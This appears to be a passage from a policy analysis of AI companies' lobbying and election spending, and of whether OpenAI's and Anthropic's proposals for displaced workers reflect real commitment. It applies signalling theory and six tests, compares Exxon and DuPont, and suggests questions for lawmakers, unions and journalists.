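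The pattern was similar in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) identified federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, as a dominant topic of AI lobbying that year. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that in the first quarter when Anthropic's lobbying spending reached $1 million, the company lobbied on data centres, export controls and a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips.

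Spending has grown quickly since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

A company has to respond to what Congress and the agencies are about to decide, and in 2026 that was more often chip exports than unemployment benefits. An Anthropic lobbyist who ignored export controls to promote wage insurance would have neglected an urgent issue for one that nobody was voting on. But companies also influence what Congress considers. The AI companies have written detailed proposals, so their lobbyists could draft bills from some of them, as Exxon's lobbyists could have drafted a carbon tax bill.

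### Money in the midterms

The AI industry spent far more on the midterm elections than on lobbying. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry. The centre, which campaigns for limits on political spending, describes the donors as a small group drowning out ordinary voters, but its total includes donors who had opposing aims.

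Leading the Future, the largest network, wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. Much of its money comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from OpenAI investors. Public First, its main rival, supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Meta has set up its own groups, which focus on state elections. Neither Leading the Future nor Public First exists to promote help for displaced workers.

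The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, of which $21.3 million (42%) went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law. These figures come from an analysis of campaign records in Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

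The campaign against the author of a safety law, and his defeat, might discourage other legislators from sponsoring a token levy or other bills on displacement, even if none of the advertisements mentions jobs. Sanders complained that it is hard to talk to AI executives when their companies can spend against their political opponents.

Brockman donated personally, so it would be unfair to treat his donations as OpenAI's, and the company's thousands of other employees may disagree with him. But he is its president, and he has not paid for a comparable campaign for the wealth fund or the shorter working week. Anthropic donated as a company, so its spending is better evidence of its priorities. It spent heavily to support safety rules that would bind it, but it is not known to have done the same for its proposals on jobs.

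Anthropic's donation to Public First shows that Steinhauser exaggerated in telling the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

The spending did not work well in the general election. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the vote. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. White reached the same conclusion in her fuller analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). These totals include a lot of cryptocurrency money, and Leading the Future had held back from competitive general-election races, spending only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny.

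Most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported lost, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it is Leading the Future's main opponent and has an interest in saying so. Candidates lose for many reasons, and probably few voters chose their representative because of AI policy. Even so, legislators may now be less afraid of the industry's money than they were after Bores lost.

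### Europe and California

AI companies have asked for regulation in general and then resisted particular laws. In 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI told officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The company wanted to keep general-purpose models out of the category with the strictest rules. Time published documents showing this in June 2023, a month after Altman had urged the US Senate to license powerful models.

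OpenAI replied that it had commented at officials' request and supported the aim of the law. It also lobbied before Altman testified, so he could have changed his mind. Google and Microsoft had argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that use AI for something risky, instead of on the developers of general-purpose models. They have a reasonable case, because a developer cannot foresee every use. But if the same reasoning were applied to displacement, employers would pay for the lay-offs and AI developers would pay nothing.

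California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, allows a closer comparison between a company's words and its actions. Salvaggio notes that the bill would have required outside audits of the most powerful models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and would have created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did. Two years later, OpenAI's industrial policy paper recommended auditing, incident reporting and wider access to AI.

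OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because rules of this kind should come from the federal government. Salvaggio accepts that the company may have objected to a state law, or to the details, more than to the general aims. But in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. If OpenAI had objected to SB 1047 only because it was a state bill, it would presumably have asked for similar requirements in a federal law.

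Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from suing developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators had made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which became law in 2025. The company has therefore supported binding safety rules more often than its main competitors, though it wanted weaker rules than the original bill contained.

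This history largely fits what experts told Wei and colleagues in 2024. In nine of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned information management, meaning that companies control what officials find out. A voluntary reporting law would leave the companies with much of that control. Few of the experts brought up donations, but the interviews predate Leading the Future, and the same people would probably give campaign money more attention now.

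### When taking a position is expensive

Anthropic has faced consequences this year for one of its political positions. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider.

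Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. The warning is weak evidence of harm, because investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so companies list almost everything that could go wrong. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. The government's order and the designation are better evidence because they had already happened.

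They show that Anthropic will sometimes keep to a position even when it could lose a lot of business. But the dispute was about weapons and surveillance, and nobody has punished the company in this way for recommending wage insurance. The closest example came in October 2025, when David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. His accusation was mainly about safety rules, and Anthropic did not lose a contract over it.

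The dispute also gives Anthropic a reason to say little about bills on jobs. While it is asking the courts to overturn the government's designation, its executives may not want to annoy the White House further by endorsing a Democratic tax bill. OpenAI has been discussing a gift of shares with the White House, and it might lose goodwill there if it supported a bill from the president's opponents.

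### Why silence is weak evidence

Most bills never come to a vote, and a company that endorses one takes on some responsibility for its details, so even a sincere company may stay silent on a bill that matches its proposals. Suppose a sincere company endorses 10% of the costly bills that match its proposals, and an insincere company endorses 2%. An outsider who starts with a 50% chance that a company is sincere should lower it only to 48% if the company stays silent on one of these bills, but raise it to 83% if the company endorses the bill. Endorsing a bill that costs the company nothing would leave the chance at 50%, because an insincere company would be just as willing to do so.

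With the same figures, silence on five costly bills would lower the chance to about 40% if the company decided on each bill separately. But a single rule, such as never endorsing a tax bill without Republican support, could explain all five decisions. The companies may also have told legislators privately what they think, or may still be studying bills that are only weeks old.

A company's silence means more when it has shown that it can take positions quickly and a journalist has asked it a direct question. Google endorsed 24 bills, so AI companies can evidently assess legislation and publish their views. OpenAI and Anthropic could have told Fortune that they liked the idea of a token levy but not the rate.

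All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, which will give the companies another chance to support them or explain what they would change.

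## How can an outsider tell commitment from positioning?

When the new Congress meets in January, an AI company could lobby for a bill to help displaced workers, publish another paper about them, or say nothing. Lobbying would probably convince more people that the company was serious. Economists have worked out when lobbying should convince people and why a paper usually shouldn't.

### What talk can convey

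Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is sincere. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows something the listener needs to make a decision, but the two want somewhat different decisions.

Suppose an AI company knows how much displacement its next models will cause, on a scale from 0 to 100, while the government thinks every value is equally likely. The government wants its response to match the displacement, but the company wants a response 10 points weaker. If the government believed exact figures from the company, the company would understate the displacement by 10, so the government can't believe them.

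The company can still credibly say whether the harm is above or below 70. If it says "below", the government chooses 35, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the government chooses 85. A company that knows the harm is exactly 70 wants a response of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. If the harm is lower than 70, the company prefers 35, and if it is higher, the company prefers 85, so it has no reason to lie. But if it wanted a response at least 25 points weaker than the government did, the government could learn nothing from what it said.

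Cheap talk can be worth listening to when the speaker's interests are close to the listener's, and a rough warning can be believable when a precise estimate would not be. But the government may not know whether an AI company has reason to overstate or understate job displacement. A company that fears regulation would understate it, while one seeking investors might exaggerate it to show how capable its models are.

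### What acts can convey

Acts can be more informative because they have costs. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence imagined employers who cannot tell which applicants are productive. They would pay 2 to someone they knew was productive and 1 to anyone else. A unit of education costs a productive person 0.5 and anyone else 1, because productive people find studying easier. If employers pay 2 only to people with 1.5 units, a productive person spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1. Anyone else would have to spend 1.5, which is more than the extra pay, so only productive people get the education. Employers can then tell from education who is productive, even if nobody learns anything useful.

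A costly signal helps an outsider tell whether a company is sincere if a sincere company would gain more from being believed than it would lose by sending the signal, while an insincere company would lose more than it gained.

Suppose a law to support displaced workers would cost each of two companies $2 billion. One is insincere and sees no benefit in the law. The other is sincere and values the law at $1.5 billion because it cares what happens to the workers, so the law would leave it only $500 million worse off. Being believed is worth $100 million to each company.

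| Act | Increase in the law's chance of passing | Average cost to the sincere company | Average cost to the insincere company | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | 0.1 percentage points | $0.5 million | $2 million | Both |
| Lobbying | 10 points | $50 million | $200 million | Only the sincere company |
| All-out campaign | 30 points | $150 million | $600 million | Neither |

With these figures, only acts that raise the law's chance by between 5 and 20 points distinguish the companies. Anything weaker is cheap enough for both, and anything stronger is too expensive even for the sincere one. (The sincere company still hopes, on balance, that the law fails. One that valued the law at more than $2 billion would lobby for it even if nobody gave it any credit.)

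An outsider can tell a committed company from one that is only positioning itself by looking for actions that would cost the second company more than the first. Even a $50 million gift to a university for research on displacement would be worthwhile for both, so it wouldn't show which kind of company the donor was.

An act is also weaker evidence of commitment when a company has more to gain from being believed. If being believed were worth $300 million instead of $100 million, the insincere company would lobby too. AI companies badly need public approval at the moment. *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* (Liu, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center report from August in which 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two years.

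### Promises that depend on something else

Many of the companies' promises would take effect only under certain conditions, which makes them cheaper to make. Suppose both companies could sign a binding promise to accept the $2 billion law if unemployment reached 10%, and both thought there was a 2% chance of that. The promise would cost the insincere company $40 million on average, so it would sign. If both thought the chance was 10%, the average cost would be $200 million for the insincere company and $50 million for the sincere one, and only the sincere one would sign. The promise is therefore better evidence of sincerity if a company makes or renews it when high unemployment looks likely.

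Anthropic has promised to support slowing displacement if unemployment reaches about 10%, a condition that is far from being met. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an economist at the company, "[didn't] see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" so far. More importantly, the promise isn't binding. Anthropic could change its mind once unemployment reached 10%, so it has risked very little by making the promise, however likely that level of unemployment is.

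Amodei's warnings make the promise slightly more informative. A company that believes its own forecasts expects to face the choice one day, so it gives up more by promising than a company that privately thinks the forecasts are exaggerated. Outsiders can't tell which kind of company they are dealing with, but they can ask it to make the promise binding. That request should worry only a company that does not intend to keep the promise or doubts the details.

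Promises that depend on rivals are cheap because the company may never have to keep them. If a company says it will act once five competitors agree, and each has a 50% chance of agreeing independently of the others, the chance that all five agree is about 3%. A $2 billion promise would cost about $63 million on average. A company that really wants its competitors bound can, for example, lobby for a law that applies to all of them.

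Competition is a weaker excuse for keeping shares than for refusing to limit sales. Giving away shares does not send customers to rivals, although investors might prefer a company that doesn't make them split ownership with the public. Altman wants the other leading developers to make the same gift as OpenAI, but Anthropic has already put 5% of its shares into its own fund without waiting for other companies.

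### Six tests

An insincere company wants to look committed while paying less than it gains from being believed. It can postpone the cost, describe it vaguely, keep the right to cancel it, control how the promise is carried out, lobby against it, or give up once people stop paying attention. There is a question for each of these:

- **Cost borne now:** has the company already given something up?
- **A specific burden:** does the proposal say what the company itself would pay or do?
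- **Irrevocability:** could the company reverse it?
- **Outside control:** does anyone independent decide whether the company has kept its word?
- **Consistency with lobbying:** does the company ask legislators for the same thing?
- **Persistence:** does it carry on when the threat of a harsher law has passed?

All six can mislead. A rich company can easily afford a signal that looks expensive. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so its shareholders would gain $1.5 billion if $200 million of research grants raised investors' confidence enough to increase that value by 0.1%. Some spending is also an investment, since a company that pays to train workers to use its own model may gain customers. A small developer that cares more about displaced workers might be unable to afford anything so visible.

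A company that proposes a specific burden on itself may expect to pass it on to customers, or the burden may hurt smaller rivals more. The proposal may also have no chance of becoming law, in which case the company loses nothing by being precise. A company whose proposal is vague may not yet know what would work.

An irrevocable commitment is good for the public only if its terms are good for the public. Proposition 22 was extremely hard to reverse, which suited the ride-hailing companies that had written it. An irrevocable gift can also tie money to a plan that turns out badly.

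The value of outside control depends on who the outsiders are and what they can do. A company can appoint trustees who share its views, and a government that owns shares may not want their price to fall. Anthropic's account of its Long-Term Benefit Trust explains that directors of an ordinary corporation answer only to stockholders, which pushes them to put stockholders' financial interests first. The trust changes who elects most of the directors, but displaced workers still have no say.

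Lobbying records are incomplete, and a trade association can argue against a policy that one of its members publicly supports. But a company may also have a good reason to oppose a particular bill even though it wants the policy the bill is meant to enact. Legislators can partly address this by asking the company what amendments would end its opposition.

Persistence is the strictest of the six. Once the threat of regulation has faded, being believed might be worth only $10 million to the sincere company in the example. Lobbying would still cost it $50 million, so it would stop, even though it cares about the workers. Only a company that wanted the law for its own sake would continue. So a company that gives up was not necessarily lying, but lawmakers should not have relied on it. Persistence also takes years to observe, by which time the chance to pass a law may be gone, and a company can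 persist with something that costs it nothing.

### Two cases with known endings

Exxon's support for a carbon tax and DuPont's support for limits on CFCs are useful to compare because Exxon's did not lead to a tax, while DuPont's led to a worldwide phase-out.

Exxon does badly on most of the tests. Endorsing the tax required no sacrifice at the time, the company could withdraw the endorsement whenever it liked, and nobody outside could hold it to its position. Its lobbyists rarely reported working on carbon pricing bills. Exxon's persistence is less clear, because it dropped the idea once the threat of cap-and-trade had passed but supported it again in 2018. An outsider who looked only at 2018 might have thought the company was committed.

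DuPont would not have looked much more committed in September 1986, when it announced its support for international limits on CFCs. It had not yet given up any sales, and nothing stopped it from changing its mind. It had also clearly failed to persist, since it stopped looking for substitutes a few years earlier when the threat of regulation faded. But the limits would place a specific burden on DuPont, which made more CFCs than anyone else. It was also asking for a treaty that governments would control, and it later backed that treaty.

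An outsider who judged by cost or persistence would have wrongly expected DuPont to back out. Judging by lobbying would have given the right answer for both companies. None of the tests directly measures whether a company would profit if its proposal worked, as DuPont expected to from its substitutes. DuPont was both positioning itself and committed. The tests are better for predicting whether a company will follow through than for identifying its motives.

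This is a weak trial of the tests, of course, because it is much easier to mark a company when the ending is known.

### The tests applied to OpenAI and Anthropic

The marks below are for the position in early December 2026.

| Test | OpenAI's April paper | OpenAI's 5% offer | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost borne now | Barely: it has awarded small grants to 14 projects | No: it has transferred nothing | Partly: it promised $350 million for research and fellowships | Partly: it has issued the shares, but to a company it owns |
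| Specific burden | No: there is no tax rate or contribution | Partly: 5% is exact, but the figure comes from press reports | Partly: it would have to report data, but its "fair share" of tax is undefined | Yes: 5% of its shares |
| Irrevocability | No: the ideas are "exploratory" | No: it can end the talks | No: it expects to revise the framework | Not yet: no published rule stops it from taking the shares back |
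| Outside control | No: AI companies would help decide how to fund the wealth fund | Only if completed: government would decide how to use the shares | No: nobody can make Anthropic support its own proposals | Partly: independent trustees elect most of its directors, but none represents workers |
| Consistency with lobbying | No: it backs a voluntary bill on job data, but it opposed audits in California that it now recommends | Partly: Altman has raised it with the president, but there is no known bill | Mostly no: it wants mandatory reporting but is known to back only a voluntary bill | Not applicable: a gift needs no new law |
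| Persistence | Too early: the threat of regulation remains | Some: Altman suggested a stake long before Sanders's bill | Too early: the threat of regulation remains | Too early: the fund is seven weeks old |

OpenAI gets a little credit for its grants because it did what it had said it would. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in August, presents them as following through on the company's promise from April. The 14 grants would cost at most $1.4 million in cash, roughly what OpenAI spends on federal lobbying in one quarter, plus credits for using its models.

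OpenAI could adopt some of the paper's ideas without spending much or waiting for a law. One is to give the public a structured way to influence how AI companies align their models. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI "could implement this tomorrow", so competition doesn't justify waiting.

OpenAI and Anthropic get different marks for lobbying because OpenAI opposed SB 1047; their known positions on bills about jobs are almost the same. Anthropic has done nothing as awkward in relation to the framework, but it has also done little to support the framework in Congress.

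The 5% offer is the hardest to judge. Investors told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt or a "political move" to gain favour with the Trump administration. The *FT* (2026), which broke the story, described OpenAI as trying to "clear political obstacles". Those suspicions are reasonable, because the news came out days after GPT-5.6 was delayed.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025, more than a year before Senator Sanders introduced his bill. So the offer did not begin as a way to defeat that bill, though it may have become one. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not support 50%. OpenAI may also have had other political reasons in 2025 for wanting the government as a shareholder.

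OpenAI could improve most of its marks by putting the offer in writing and dropping the condition that its rivals do the same. No rival had indicated by July that it would take part. A deal might also need an act of Congress, so OpenAI could publish the bill it wants and lobby for it.

Anthropic's fund is the closest of the four to a costly signal. If the company gives away 5% of its shares, its other shareholders come out ahead only if the gift raises the company's value by more than 5%, which is a lot to expect from good publicity. But if Anthropic privately thought there was only a 10% chance that it would ever hand over the shares, the announcement would cost its shareholders about $7 billion on average instead of $70 billion, and they might recover that through a slightly higher share price.

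Lise Buyer, who advises companies on going public, told Liu that the timing was "beneficial from an image perspective". She also called the timing mandatory for a company preparing its offering, so it tells us little about the motive. Now that Anthropic has sold its shares, it has one less reason to impress investors. The fund's rules, once published, will be much better evidence than the announcement, because they will show whether Anthropic can take back the fund's shares.

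Adding up the marks into a score would be a mistake because the tests are not equally important. If Anthropic gave the shares irrevocably to an independent trust for displaced workers, those workers would depend little on the company's lobbying or continued interest. They depend on both when a company has only made proposals.

### Insincere words can still bind

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described how people can hold others to words they did not fully mean. *The Community Trap* (2001) asks why the European Union agreed to admit countries such as Poland and Hungary. Several member states expected to lose money or influence and preferred to offer something short of membership. But the members had said for decades that their community was for all of democratic Europe. Supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of this, and the reluctant governments could not openly refuse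 without contradicting themselves. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

AI companies have published statements that a senator could read back to an executive who had come to oppose a tax. Anthropic wrote that if AI companies earn transformative returns, "they have an obligation to ensure those returns are broadly shared". OpenAI acknowledged a risk that the gains from AI could "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI".

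Senators Hawley and Warner tried something like this when they cited Amodei's prediction in support of their bill on AI-related layoffs, but so far it has not trapped Anthropic.

Entrapment is probably harder with companies than it was with European governments. Those governments had to face each other at meetings for years, and they cared about belonging to the same community. A company's critics are more scattered, and its executives can say that circumstances have changed. For example, the phrase "deliver value" in the Business Roundtable's statement was vague enough that the companies could oppose their shareholders' proposals for putting it into practice without obviously contradicting it.

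If entrapment worked reliably, companies would publish less. The white paper in the earlier example cost the insincere company only $2 million because it raised the law's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. If campaigners could use the paper to raise that chance by 6 points, it would cost the company $120 million, more than the company gained from being believed. An insincere company that expected this would stay silent or use words such as "could" and "explore".

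*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, 2013) is more hopeful about what companies say on corporate social responsibility. It argues that a gap between a company's words and its conduct is not always hypocrisy. When managers announce an ideal they have not reached, employees and outsiders can start to expect it, and the company may improve as a result. This would never happen if critics allowed companies to talk only about what they had already achieved.

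OpenAI's promise of computing power gives the argument only limited support. Critics could hold the company to the 20% figure, but the team did not get the computing power. Responsible Care fits the argument a little better, because the chemical industry added outside certification after researchers compared its conduct with its ideals.

Aspirational talk seems most likely to help when someone inside or outside the company has figures showing that the company is falling short and some power to make it do better. Displaced workers currently have neither the figures nor the power.

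### What outsiders could ask for

Lawmakers can ask for things that an insincere company would be reluctant to provide. When sponsors reintroduce this year's bills in January, they could ask each AI company to name one it would support, or to send the amendments that would win its support. If Anthropic says it will pay its fair share, a committee can ask for a rate. The company might reasonably answer with a range and explain what it depends on, which would still be more useful than "fair share."

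Outsiders could also ask for a deposit. A company that promises help at 10% unemployment could put shares into an independent trust now. The trust would sell some of them so that it could still pay if the company failed. If unemployment reached 10%, the trust would pay displaced workers. If that had not happened by 2036, the company would get everything back. An insincere company might agree because it expected to get its shares back, but if it was wrong, the workers would still be paid. The terms would also need to cover people who stop looking for work.

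A law could make OpenAI's plan for an automatically expanding safety net binding. According to Quartz, the extra benefits would also phase out automatically as the job market recovered. Legislators could ask OpenAI which thresholds it would accept for starting and ending the benefits, and write those into a bill before anyone knows when the benefits will be needed.

Unions have few members in the jobs most exposed to AI, but they can use AI companies' advice when they bargain with employers. Anthropic tells firms to decide in advance how they will use the time that AI saves, "rather than defaulting to headcount reductions". A union at a firm that uses Claude could ask for that commitment in its contract, along with notice of any job cuts. Anthropic also says it gives business customers training and encourages them to use AI in ways that build workers' abilities. Unions could ask Anthropic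 how many customers took the training and what happened to those customers' staff.

OpenAI has urged employers to share their savings from AI through better pensions, health cover or shorter hours. It could start by doing this for its own contractors, and unions could ask it to publish the results.

Journalists could help by reporting exactly how firm a statement is. Fortune (2026) began its story about OpenAI's April paper by saying that Altman wanted Washington to tax AI's winners and had "put it in writing". The paper said that policymakers "could" do so. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reported that Anthropic might add more shares if it met revenue targets, but Anthropic had tied the additions to the company's value. A reader who relied on Rao's report might expect more shares after a good year of sales, even if the company's value had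 fallen.

Reporters could also help by returning to these stories after the announcement. By next spring they could ask Anthropic for the fund's rules, the baseline for adding shares, and a list of anyone outside the company who has received money. They could ask OpenAI whether its 5% offer still stands, and whether it would give the shares if nobody else did.
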